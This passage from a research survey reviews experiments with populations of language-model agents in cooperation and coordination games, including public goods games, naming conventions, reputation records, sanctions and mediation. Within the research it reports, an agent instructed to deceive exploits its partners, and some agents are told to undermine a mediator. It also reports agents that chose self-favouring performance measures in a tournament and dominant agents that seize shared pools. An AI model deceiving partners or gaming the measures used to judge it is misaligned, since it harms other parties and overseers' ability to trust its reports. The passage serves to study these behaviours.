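If AI agents behaved like people, researchers could use them to extend the laboratory experiments to groups of thousands. Most attempts to reproduce public goods experiments with AI agents have used very small groups. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) repeated three of these experiments with groups of three or four agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared groups of four agents with data on people in Switzerland, using versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

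Even at that size, the agents did not behave like people. The Swiss participants cut their contributions by an average of 0.91 tokens a round, out of 20, while the agents' contributions stayed level or rose, whatever the size of the model. When Teo told the largest model what the others would contribute, it responded about as strongly as people who match others' contributions. But it did not revise its play from round to round as people do, and it seldom cut its contribution even when the instructions announced the last round. Teo cites other research in which more capable models do defect in the last round.

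One experiment did reproduce an effect of group size, but the effect depended on how the agents were designed. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) repeated a classic bystander study, in which people are less likely to help when others are present. With one design, the share of agents that took responsibility fell from 100 percent in groups of two to 62 percent in groups of three and 38 percent in groups of six, much as it does among people. With another design, nearly all agents took responsibility at every group size. The researchers suggest that agents that see themselves as responsible will act however many others are present.

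*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) also found that both people and AI agents did worse in larger groups, but group members had no conflicting interests in that task.

No study seems to have repeated the experiments of Isaac and colleagues with AI agents, holding the MPCR constant while the group grows from 4 to 100. Such a study would need a condition in which contributions are worthless, to detect agents that contribute out of habit. These agents would probably contribute in groups of any size, and the experimenter could easily mistake this for cooperation that survives growth. Huynh and colleagues found that four of their five models contributed about as much as usual when the risk of catastrophe was zero and contributing helped nobody. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered removed most of these contributions in two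 of the four and reduced them in a third.

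## Experiments on how large AI populations settle on a common choice

Agents can fail to cooperate even if none of them tries to cheat. In a volunteer's dilemma where one agent needs to report a fault, it could be the agent with the lowest identification number or the one with the highest. If each of those two leaves it to the other, nobody reports the fault.

Choosing a rule is a coordination game, but following it may be a social dilemma. For example, an agent may gain by exceeding an agreed limit on requests. The experiments below test only whether a large population can settle on a rule, because no agent in them ever gains by breaking an agreement.

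### Choosing a word in pairs

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of populations ranging from two agents to more than 10,000. The agents played the naming game, in which a program repeatedly picks two agents at random and each chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50. Each agent then sees its partner's word and remembers its last five encounters.

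Agents always play in pairs, so the payoffs stay the same as the population grows. This makes the effect of population size easier to isolate than in Willis and colleagues' public goods game, where larger groups also meant a smaller return on each contribution. The instructions describe a game with a single partner and don't mention a population, so no agent is trying to establish a common word.

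Asking a model for every choice would have cost too much. But an agent remembers at most five encounters, each with four possible outcomes, so it can have only 1,365 different memories. For each memory, the researchers extracted the probability that a model would choose each word, and simulated agents then chose at random with those probabilities. They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, with eleven pairs of words. All agents in a population used the same model.

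The shortcut seems to reproduce the model's behavior accurately. In a preprint with the same title, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared Phi-4's extracted probabilities with its actual answers for 64 memories. Four differed significantly at the 5 percent level, close to the roughly three expected by chance.

### Preferences that no single agent has

Populations of 24 agents departed from their members' initial preferences in three ways. Some amplified a preference, as when Llama agents favoured "Mexican" over "American" before their first encounter and their populations settled on "Mexican" even more reliably. Interaction also created preferences, with initially neutral agents usually settling on "African" rather than "White". It could also reverse a preference. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but their populations tended to settle on "gay".

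The direction also depended on the model. Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences.

In an earlier experiment, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) showed how neutral agents can produce a biased population. Their paper, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, describes Llama 3.1 agents choosing between the letters Q and M. The agents' first choices were split almost evenly. They nearly always repeated their letter after a match and switched to their partner's after a mismatch.

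The difference appeared after two mismatches in a row, so testing a single agent with an empty memory would not have revealed it. Agents that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, but those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. By the third choice, agents chose M 56 percent of the time, and all 40 test populations eventually settled on it.

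### Why chance matters less in a large population

Flint and colleagues report how often populations of GPT-4o agents of different sizes, choosing between "White" and "African", settled on "African", the favoured word. The middle column shows how far chance typically shifts an even split if each agent makes one neutral choice.

| Population size (N) | Typical shift from an even split | Chance of settling on the favoured word |
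|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 points | 0.599 |
| 10 | 16 points | 0.720 |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1.00 |

In a small population, a word can take an early lead by luck and soon fill most agents' memories, and the agents then keep repeating it. Lucky and unlucky encounters nearly cancel out in a large population, so the slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides the outcome. A bias of 6 points, like the one toward M, is much smaller than the typical chance shift among ten agents but about four times the typical chance shift among a thousand.

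The researchers describe a very large population with a rate equation:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k. The first term removes agents from that share, because each new encounter changes what an agent remembers. The double sum adds the agents that arrive at memory k. An agent with memory i meets a partner with memory j with probability x_i x_j, and P_k(i, j), which comes from the model, is the probability that the agent then has memory k. For example, if the agent chooses "African" with probability 0.6 and its partner with probability 0.7, the agent adds a match on "African" to its memory with probability 0.42.

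The equation contains neither N nor any random term, so if all agents start with empty memories, the shares always follow the same path to the same end point. Real populations follow this path more closely as they grow.

A population that always settles on one word might still be able to sustain the other. The equation has a rest point for each word, where every agent remembers only that word. By the preprint's calculations, both rest points are stable for all eleven word pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4, so a population already using the less favoured word would return to it after a small disturbance. With Llama, both are stable for only two pairs. A large GPT-4o population therefore settles on "African" because of its starting state, and an operator could probably make it use "White" by starting every agent with a few matches on that word.

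This affects whether we should call the result a norm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) uses variation between runs, among other criteria, as a sign that the population could have settled on something else. Above a certain population size, that variation disappears even when the alternative is stable.

### How large is large?

The critical population size is the size above which every population that reaches agreement settles on the same word. It was two for Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White". Tests of single agents would not have predicted this range, because single Qwen agents were close to neutral on every pair, but at intermediate sizes their populations were much more biased on some pairs than on others.

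Population size can also change which word agents are more likely to settle on. The reversal from "straight" to "gay" among Llama agents appeared only in populations of six or more.

A few populations never agreed. Larger Llama populations were less likely to settle on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". Agreement on either "less" or "more" is unstable. For "old" and "young", agreement on one word is unstable, and agreement on the other is on the border between stable and unstable. More time would probably not help, since these populations drift away whenever they come close to agreement. Among Qwen agents choosing between "husband" and "wife", only small populations failed to agree, because chance sometimes pushed them toward a word on which agreement was barely stable.

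Otherwise, larger populations did not take much longer to agree. The usual number of rounds needed to reach agreement rose only with the logarithm of population size, where a round has as many encounters as there are agents. Flint and colleagues found the same general pattern when they changed the payoffs or the agents' memory length, and when agents gave each other brief reasons for their choices, though they could test this last version only over a narrower range of sizes.

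### When agents see everyone's choice

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) found that agreement becomes harder as a group grows. They showed each agent a list of all the others' current choices between two arbitrary options and asked which it wanted to support. Agents updated one at a time, had no memory and received no reward for agreeing.

Most models tended to follow the majority. If m is the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, an agent chooses the first with a probability of about

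P(m) = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1].

β is the majority force. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β rises it follows the majority more reliably. If β is below 1, no lasting majority forms in a large group. Above 1, a majority forms, but some agents may keep leaving it.

If β is 2, an agent still chooses the opposite option 1.8 percent of the time when all the others agree. In a group of 50, that is about one dissenter at a time, so the group often becomes unanimous by chance. In a group of 1,000, there are about 20 dissenters, and unanimity almost never happens. To keep the expected number of dissenters to about one, β must be at least ½ ln N, which rises slowly with the group size N.

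For most models, β fell as the list of other agents got longer. It dropped below the required level at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was still well above that level at 1,000 agents, the largest number tested.

In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o agents stopped reaching full agreement at a group size of about 80, but populations of 1,000 always agreed in Flint and colleagues' naming game. Each agent in the naming game receives at most five past encounters, regardless of population size. It also earns points for matching and may have a built-in bias toward one word. De Marzo and colleagues removed such biases by randomly swapping the names of the options. They also required every agent to agree, whereas Flint and colleagues required 98 percent of recent encounters to be matches. With a β of 2, a group of 1,000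 doesn't reach full agreement, but about 98 percent of its members support the same option, which would be enough for many practical rules.

The size limit may also be disappearing in newer models. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured β for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500 agents. As groups grew, β stayed about the same or rose, while the agents' own preferences tended to weaken.

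Agreeing on a number seems harder than choosing between two options. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), agents exchanged proposals and reasons with the whole group. They often failed to agree even though they had no stake in which number they chose, and larger groups did worse.

Computer scientists proved long ago that N ordinary programs can reach agreement even if B of them are faulty or hostile, as long as N is at least 3B + 1. A group of 64 can therefore tolerate 21 such programs. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that prompted agents can fail to agree even when the number of faulty or hostile agents is well below this limit. An operator that needs agreement would therefore do better to have the agents run a standard protocol than to let them talk until they agree.

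### How many agents can overturn a convention?

Once a population has a convention, a few members can sometimes change it. Flint Ashery and colleagues started with populations in which every agent remembered only one letter. They then introduced committed agents, which always used the other letter, and looked for the smallest number of them that made the whole population switch.

| Model | Population size | Committed agents needed against the favoured letter | Committed agents needed against the other letter |
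|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any outside pressure. With these payoffs, an agent gains by switching only if more than half its partners use the other letter. In all but one case, the population switched with fewer committed agents than that, so some agents must have changed letters before they stood to gain from it.

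Each model was tested at only one population size, so we don't know whether the number of committed agents needed to overturn the favoured letter grows in proportion to the population. If it does, a population of 10,000 Llama 3 agents would require 1,250 committed agents. A user with one agent couldn't supply that many, but a company that can start thousands of copies could.

Committed agents may have a lasting effect on a population's choice even after they leave. In one test by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 35 agents that always supported one political position joined 50 Gemma agents that had settled on the opposite one. The 50 switched and did not switch back when the 35 left. On energy policy, even 225 committed agents changed the majority only temporarily, because Gemma's preference for renewable energy over fossil fuels was strong enough to reverse the change.

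### Do the agents already know the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such experiments. They showed the instructions from the 2024 naming game to 14 models. Most models' answers identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as a good strategy, and many predicted that the players would converge. If the models are drawing on such descriptions, the populations may only be reproducing published results.

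In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues respond that every model they asked described itself as facing a single partner. If agents stuck with their first successful word, a population would find it harder to agree, since different pairs would stick with different words. The models' knowledge of the game also doesn't explain why a neutral population favours M, or why a few committed agents can overturn a convention.

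The objection weakens the claim that these conventions arise spontaneously, as they might among people who had never heard of the game. It matters less for predicting what AI agents will do, because deployed agents have the same training. Recall also does not easily explain the effect of population size, since Flint and colleagues used the same choice probabilities at every size.

### Reliable agreement on a poor rule

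Agreement is useful only if the agreed rule is reasonably good. Suppose agents can exchange data in either of two formats. Each agent gains 100 points when both use the better format, gains 60 when both use the worse one, and loses 50 when their formats differ. If everyone uses the worse format, an agent that switches alone ends up 110 points worse off per encounter. An agent is better off switching only once more than 42 percent of the others have switched, so the population may keep the worse format even though every member would prefer the better one.

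The results from Flint and colleagues suggest how a population could settle on a poor rule, although their experiments did not test this because both words in their game had the same payoff. If the model's responses favor the worse format, and the difference in payoffs does not outweigh that bias, a large population would choose the worse format every time. If a thousand agents were instead split into separate groups of ten, different groups might settle on different formats, and at least some would end up with the better one.

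There is more direct evidence that a population can keep a position its members disfavour. When 45 of 50 Gemma agents started with a political position the model normally rejects, the whole population ended up supporting it in nearly all runs. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found that this could happen on more than 60 percent of the 100 opinion pairs they tested with Gemma, about 60 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30 percent with GPT-5 mini.

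Tests on small groups could easily miss such problems. A developer who tried four Llama agents on "straight" and "gay" would not see the reversal that appears with six. With "old" and "young", small populations would agree even though large ones fail to. Repeating a small test would only measure the odds for that size more precisely.

Researchers can save compute by extracting a model's choice probabilities once and using them to simulate populations of many sizes. This works for a game with two words and 1,365 possible memories, but agents that exchange long messages have far too many possible memories to list.

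### Identical agents with nothing to argue about

Most of these results come from populations in which every agent runs on the same model. These agents share the same bias, so their responses reinforce one another. If half a population ran on Qwen and half on GPT-4o, one half would tend toward "her" and the other toward "his". Flint and colleagues did not test mixed populations. A mixed population might take longer to agree, settle on the choice of the model whose agents are less likely to switch, or remain divided.

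Any two agents could also meet, which is unusual in practice. An agent that books travel, for example, may deal with the same few airlines all year. Agents that interact with only three fixed neighbours in a network of 16 sometimes split into groups with different conventions, according to *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026). *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) applies Flint and colleagues' choice probabilities to networks and allows 100,000 rounds instead of 1,000, but it still has a separate category for word pairs on which agents do not converge.

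Flint and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models follow majorities differently, so the critical population sizes in the study probably do not apply to agents in use today. However, the general reason chance matters less in larger populations does not depend on the model.

The agents also had no users with conflicting interests. If a company earns money when others adopt its data format, its agents have a reason to hold out for that format even when most of the population uses another. Committed agents behave a little like the company's agents, but they never bargain or give in. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says his results show "a basic ingredient is in place" but not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

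## Experiments on visibility, reputation and sanctions among AI agents

The agents in the simulations by Willis and colleagues saw only how many others had cooperated, and they could not reward, punish or exclude anyone. Other researchers have kept the number of agents fixed, usually at ten or fewer, and varied what the agents could see or do. Their results do not directly show what would happen among hundreds of agents, but we can work out what each mechanism would need more of as a group grew, such as records, messages or money for sanctions.

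### Four mechanisms compared

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, three with two players and one with three. They told each agent to maximise its own points. When agents played a game once with nothing to support cooperation, the recent models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in the two-player games.

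The researchers then added one mechanism at a time:

- Repetition: agents kept the same partner, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one.
- Reputation: agents met new partners each round and saw what those partners had done in the last three rounds. In a fuller version, they also saw how the partners' own earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation: agents could hand their decision to a program whose plan everyone knew. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, the program might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so neither gains by refusing.
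- Contracts: agents could agree on payments to one another that depended on what each of them did.

In the table, 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the score after a simulation in which users switch to the models that earn more.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
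| Reputation | 32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

In theory, all the mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among patient, rational players, although the proof for the shorter reputation record meets a slightly weaker standard than the others. The differences between the mechanisms therefore come mostly from how the models used them.

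The gap between repetition and reputation matters most in larger populations because agents there meet the same partner less often. Replacing a fixed partner with new ones cut the score from 59 to 32, even though agents could see each partner's record. They used the records badly, cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Fuller records did not help either, although Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky's theory suggests that context should make a record more useful. Reputation might do better once users drop the weaker models, as repetition did, but the researchers could not run that calculation for reputation.

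Contracts did best at first, and their payments would hardly have to grow with the group. In the three-player public goods game, a lone free rider earns 2, whereas each player earns 1.5 if all three contribute. A contract that makes a free rider pay the others 0.6 therefore makes free riding unprofitable. If the multiplier stays at 1.5, an agent never gains more than 1 by free riding, whatever the group size.

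Reaching an agreement would get harder with more agents, though. Every agent in the experiment proposed a contract and then voted on all the proposals, so each of 64 agents would have 64 proposals to read. If a contract took effect only when everyone accepted it, and each agent accepted 95 percent of the time, three agents would succeed 86 percent of the time and 64 agents only 4 percent. A service could avoid the vote by setting the terms and making every user accept them on joining, but someone would still have to check what each of the 64 agents had contributed.

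### Showing who contributed

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared anonymous with public contributions in groups of ten agents. All the agents in a group ran on the same model (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3). In each of ten rounds, every agent decided what share of its wealth to put into a pool with a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.3. After each round, agents in the anonymous version learned only the group's average contribution, while those in the public version saw what each agent had given.

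Contributions typically started at about 55 percent of wealth. In the researchers' statistical model, they then fell by 3.1 percentage points a round in the baseline condition. Making contributions public eliminated this decline, and adding one program that always contributed everything had almost the same effect.

The 108 games are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The researchers ran only three games for each combination of conditions and turned off the models' randomness, so ten agents with the same model and instructions are far from ten independent tests. The improvement also depended on the setting, since most agents went back to self-interest when the researchers moved them to a single-round game with nine strangers. An operator would therefore probably have to keep contributions visible all the time, rather than use visibility to teach agents a lasting habit.

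In a group of ten, each agent reads nine figures a round, one for each other agent. In a group of 1,000, each agent would read 999, and the group as a whole would read almost a million. De Marzo and colleagues found that several older models responded less reliably to other agents' choices as the list of choices got longer, so visibility might have less effect in larger groups even if the agents could read everything.

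Showing agents only a total, the obvious shortcut, may remove the benefit of letting them see each other's actions. In a pricing game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents learned to cooperate when they saw each other's actions but behaved erratically when they saw only the sum, although the sum was all they needed to work out their payoffs. A short list of the heaviest users might work better, and a service that logs requests could produce one with little effort for any number of agents.

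### Talking over a shared lake

In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, under the same rules as the shared pool in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. Groups of GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 agents kept the fishery going for all 12 months, while groups of smaller or older models exhausted it within two. Five GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each in the first month and emptied the lake before they could talk. When told in their instructions what would happen if everyone took too much, agents using the same model kept the fishery going for the full year.

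The researchers also mixed two of the models:

| GPT-4o-mini agents | DeepSeek-V3 agents | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 12.0 |
| 0 | 5 | 12.0 |

In one conversation, a DeepSeek agent named the GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught more than the rest and suggested a limit of 10 tons each, which the other agent accepted. Confronting an agent this way only works if the lake survives until the agents talk. The experiment used very few runs. A single GPT-4o-mini agent among four GPT-4-turbo agents still led to collapse within about four months.

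The story also affects whether a model passes. In another version, the five agents shared a house and had to remove rubbish instead of limiting their catch. The arithmetic was the same, but nearly all the models succeeded, including several that had emptied the lake of fish.

If every agent sends one message a month and reads everyone else's, five agents read 20 messages in total and 64 agents read 4,032. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* that discussions like those in GovSim scaled badly for this reason. Their agents instead propose a rule and then vote, which takes two model calls per agent per round. Each voter still has to read the different proposals, and a larger group may produce more of them. If the proposals are numbers, such as a limit on requests, a program can take the median without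 any agent reading them.

Communication can also help a deceptive agent at the others' expense. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, grouped one agent instructed to deceive with three well-meaning ones, all running on Gemma 3 12B. Each agent could either harvest apples or clean to keep the apples growing. When the agents could send messages, the deceiver's payoff rose from 3.76 to 7.13 a round, while each of the others' fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The group's total rose slightly, so someone looking only at the total would think communication had helped.

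In two-player games, messages helped honest agents instead. An honest agent could explain an accidental defection, and a partner that stopped believing a deceiver could stop cooperating with it. In the group of four, withdrawing cooperation meant stopping the cleaning, which would have hurt everyone. Adding members would not remove this problem and would make each promise harder to check.

### Paying to punish

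People in public goods experiments cooperate more when they can penalise particular members. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would pay to do so. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent either added one token to another member's payoff or took away three.

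| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They punished more often than they rewarded, while every AI model did the opposite. GPT-4o practically never punished, yet all its agents contributed more than 5 tokens. The more cooperative models seem to have contributed because they were inclined to, so the experiment shows little about whether their sanctions would deter a determined free rider. Sugaya and Wolitzky's theory suggests that rewards among members cannot sustain contributions in a large population where some agents always defect, so rewards, the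 sanction the models used more, would probably fail first as numbers grew.

The researchers blame reasoning for the free riding, because o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models and the others in the study are not. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defect with or without reasoning. However, they told each agent to maximise its own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave no goal. Huynh and colleagues found that a similar instruction removed most of the pointless contributions of some models. The difference between the two studies may therefore be due as much to the instructions as to the models.

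As the group grows, punishing a free rider costs only slightly more, but the punisher gets much less back. Suppose a member punishes a free rider just enough to cancel the gain from keeping all 20 tokens, and the free rider then contributes everything from the next round on. The punisher receives only its own share of those contributions.

| Group size | Tokens spent on punishment | Punisher's return per round | Rounds to recover the cost |
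|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 4.6 | 2 |
| 64 | 7 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.03 | 219 |

Members of a large group would do better to pay into a common fund, which an operator could use for random audits. Seven tokens split among 64 members is about 0.1 each. AI agents may prefer a central fund like this. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes 30 runs in which agents discussed what rules to adopt. They often suggested penalties, but always ones that a central authority would administer, and never proposed that members pay to punish each other.

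### Private opinions or one central record

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was one of the early studies of reputation among AI agents. It used a donor game, in which one agent can give up something to help another and may later receive help from a different agent. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, its main finding was that various social norms emerge when agents interact repeatedly and selection acts over generations. The study is now mostly of historical interest because the models it tested are several generations old.

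More recent agents can spread reputations themselves. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) let self-interested agents gossip about each other with no central record. The agents identified defectors and stopped helping them, which protected cooperation when malicious agents joined. Better reasoning did not lead to more free riding in this study. Models with stronger reasoning cooperated when it was in their interest, while ordinary chat models often cooperated even when it was not.

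Gossip works less well if agents end up with different opinions. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a 2018 theoretical study in which well-known reputation rules became unstable once agents' private observations diverged. If one agent refuses to help a known cheat, another agent that has not heard about the cheat may think the refusal was selfish and refuse to help the first agent.

A central record avoids such disagreements and needs only N entries for N agents. If every pair keeps its own history, there are N(N − 1)/2 histories, so their number grows with the square of the population. The following table assumes that agents meet in random pairs, once a round for 100 rounds.

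| Agents | Pairwise histories | Meetings per history | Entries in a central record | Meetings per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 11 | 10 | 100 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 1.6 | 64 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |

Nearly all of the pairwise histories are empty, which is a bigger problem than their number because storage is cheap. Among 1,000 agents, two agents that meet have no shared history about nine times in ten, while the central entry still covers 100 meetings.

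A central record creates a new risk because every agent relies on the same entry about a possible partner. Suppose 1 percent of records wrongly describe an honest agent as a cheat. With pairwise histories, about 10 of an honest agent's 999 possible partners would refuse to deal with it. If 1,000 honest agents shared a central record, nobody would deal with 10 of them. The average number of refusals is the same, but the central record concentrates them on a few agents. Anyone who controls the record can also falsely list chosen agents as cheats, or clear a cheat they favour.

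Whoever designs a measure of conduct can bias it in their own favour. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic in which competing agents set up a performance tournament and the losers stood down. The winner had chosen measures that favoured it. A record of conduct would be safer if both parties to a deal had to sign each entry and could keep copies, because an auditor could then detect changes.

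A reputation score can mislead even when it is based on accurate records, if the formula is poor. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, gave each agent in a simulated market a public score between 0 and 1. After each trade, the new score was 90 percent of the old one, plus 0.1 if the agent had dealt honestly. An agent that cheats in every tenth trade would keep its score between 0.85 and 0.94. New agents start at 1, so a cheat that could open a new account would look more trustworthy than before.

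### A mediator that completes the trade

Ng and Shen's market had 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods, needed the other two, and could trade with seven to nine neighbours. An agent could cheat by taking the offered goods and delivering nothing. Across 200 rounds, the researchers added up to 16 disruptive agents and compared eight conditions, including public scores, contracts, paid sanctions and a court.

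Mediation worked best. It let agents hand a trade to a neutral program that made sure both sides delivered. Ng and Shen then gave some agents instructions to undermine mediation, testing six versions. The most effective version reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3 percent but did not collapse the market, and the researchers conclude that mediation can be weakened but not destroyed.

A mediator's workload grows only in proportion to the number of trades. If each agent trades once a round, the mediator handles 9 trades for 18 agents and 5,000 for 10,000, which is easy for software. It also doesn't need an agent's history, so a cheat gains nothing in mediated trades by opening a new account. Of these mechanisms, mediation seems the most likely to keep working as the number of agents grows, as long as the mediator controls whatever they exchange. An online service can hold back requests that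 exceed a limit, but no program can limit the use of a resource that agents can reach without it.

The mediator in this experiment was part of the simulation, so it never made a mistake or took a bribe. A real mediator would have the same power as the keeper of a central record, and if it failed, every trade that depended on it would stop.

### Do agents respond to others as people do?

Visibility and reputation help only if agents respond sensibly to what they see. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game, six agents see everyone's contributions and lose their savings with some probability if the group misses its target. At a 10 percent risk, agents keep 36 units on average if nobody contributes, compared with 20 if everyone contributes a fair share. At a 90 percent risk, they keep only 4 on average if nobody contributes. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people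 reached the target in half their games at the 90 percent risk and in none at the 10 percent risk.

Four of the five AI models contributed almost the same amount at every risk above zero. Three of them could usually identify which choice paid more when the researchers asked separately, but this hardly affected what they contributed. For the four models, partners' behaviour explained between 69 and 92 percent of the variation in contributions, while the risk and its interaction with partners explained at most 5 percent.

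Some of these reactions were the opposite of human reciprocity. Qwen3-235B contributed about 30 units when its partners gave nothing and about 20 when they gave the maximum. Publishing everyone's contributions would not discourage free riding among such agents, because the others would contribute more in response.

One unreliable partner could also make a careful group fail. Groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but replacing one agent with Qwen cut their success to 11 games out of 30, because Qwen usually skipped the last payment. If 2 percent of a population behaved this way, a random group of six would have an 89 percent chance of containing no such agent, while a group of 64 would have a 27 percent chance. Larger groups would therefore fail more often if a single missed payment were enough to cause failure. Asking every agent to pay slightly more than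 its fair share would help, and groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which tended to overpay a little, coped with the same partner.

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with people in a much larger population. They placed 625 agents on a grid where each played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. In a second network of 604 agents, the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. Agents saw only their neighbours' previous choices and payoffs, so the amount they had to read did not depend on the size of the population.

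Of nine models, Llama 4 came closest to the human results. On the grid, its agents cooperated 29 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off in both groups. The researchers had picked Llama 4 for its resemblance to people, so we would expect some agreement in the totals.

Individual decisions by people and agents were less similar. On the grid, cooperation rates varied more among people (a standard deviation of 17 percentage points) than among agents (7 points). People who had just defected also responded differently to cooperative neighbours than agents who had just defected, and on the grid the two responses were in opposite directions.

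Changing neighbours every round reduced cooperation among people by 8 points in both networks. Among the agents, it reduced cooperation by 5 points on the grid but raised it by 5 in the other network. These figures seem to come from a single simulated run per condition, so the rise could be chance. Still, they give little reason to assume that agents value a familiar partner as people do. A population of agents can have overall cooperation levels similar to those of people even if its members would react quite differently to a new rule.

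### Unequal power and stakes

The few experiments that have tested unequal stakes among AI agents are very small. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), groups of four agents shared a resource, and in some versions one agent held a dominant position. When all four had equal power, each of six models divided the payoffs almost equally. In the most unequal version, an index of equality fell by 20.5 percent on average. Dominant GPT-4o-mini agents took 95.5 percent of what was left in the pool, while dominant o3 agents took 20.5 percent. A larger group would not dilute this kind of power, because if one of 64 agents could take 95 percent of a pool, the other 63 would share the remaining 5 percent.

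Differences in what agents gain can also end cooperation. In the two-player version of the pricing game, agents still held back when one valued the good slightly more than the other. Once the gap was large, both suddenly switched to acting in their own interest. If members' valuations vary at random, the gap between the highest and lowest tends to widen as the group grows, so a large group may be more likely to include a pair that cannot cooperate.

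Tests of unequal wealth have used even fewer agents. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* gave three players $20, $50 and $80, while *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) paired one model with a single scripted partner. Neither design can test Olson's argument that a member with a very large stake will provide a good for everyone else. A test would need groups of several sizes, each with one agent that gains more from the good than the good costs, to see whether the others still contribute.

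## What has been observed among AI agents in use

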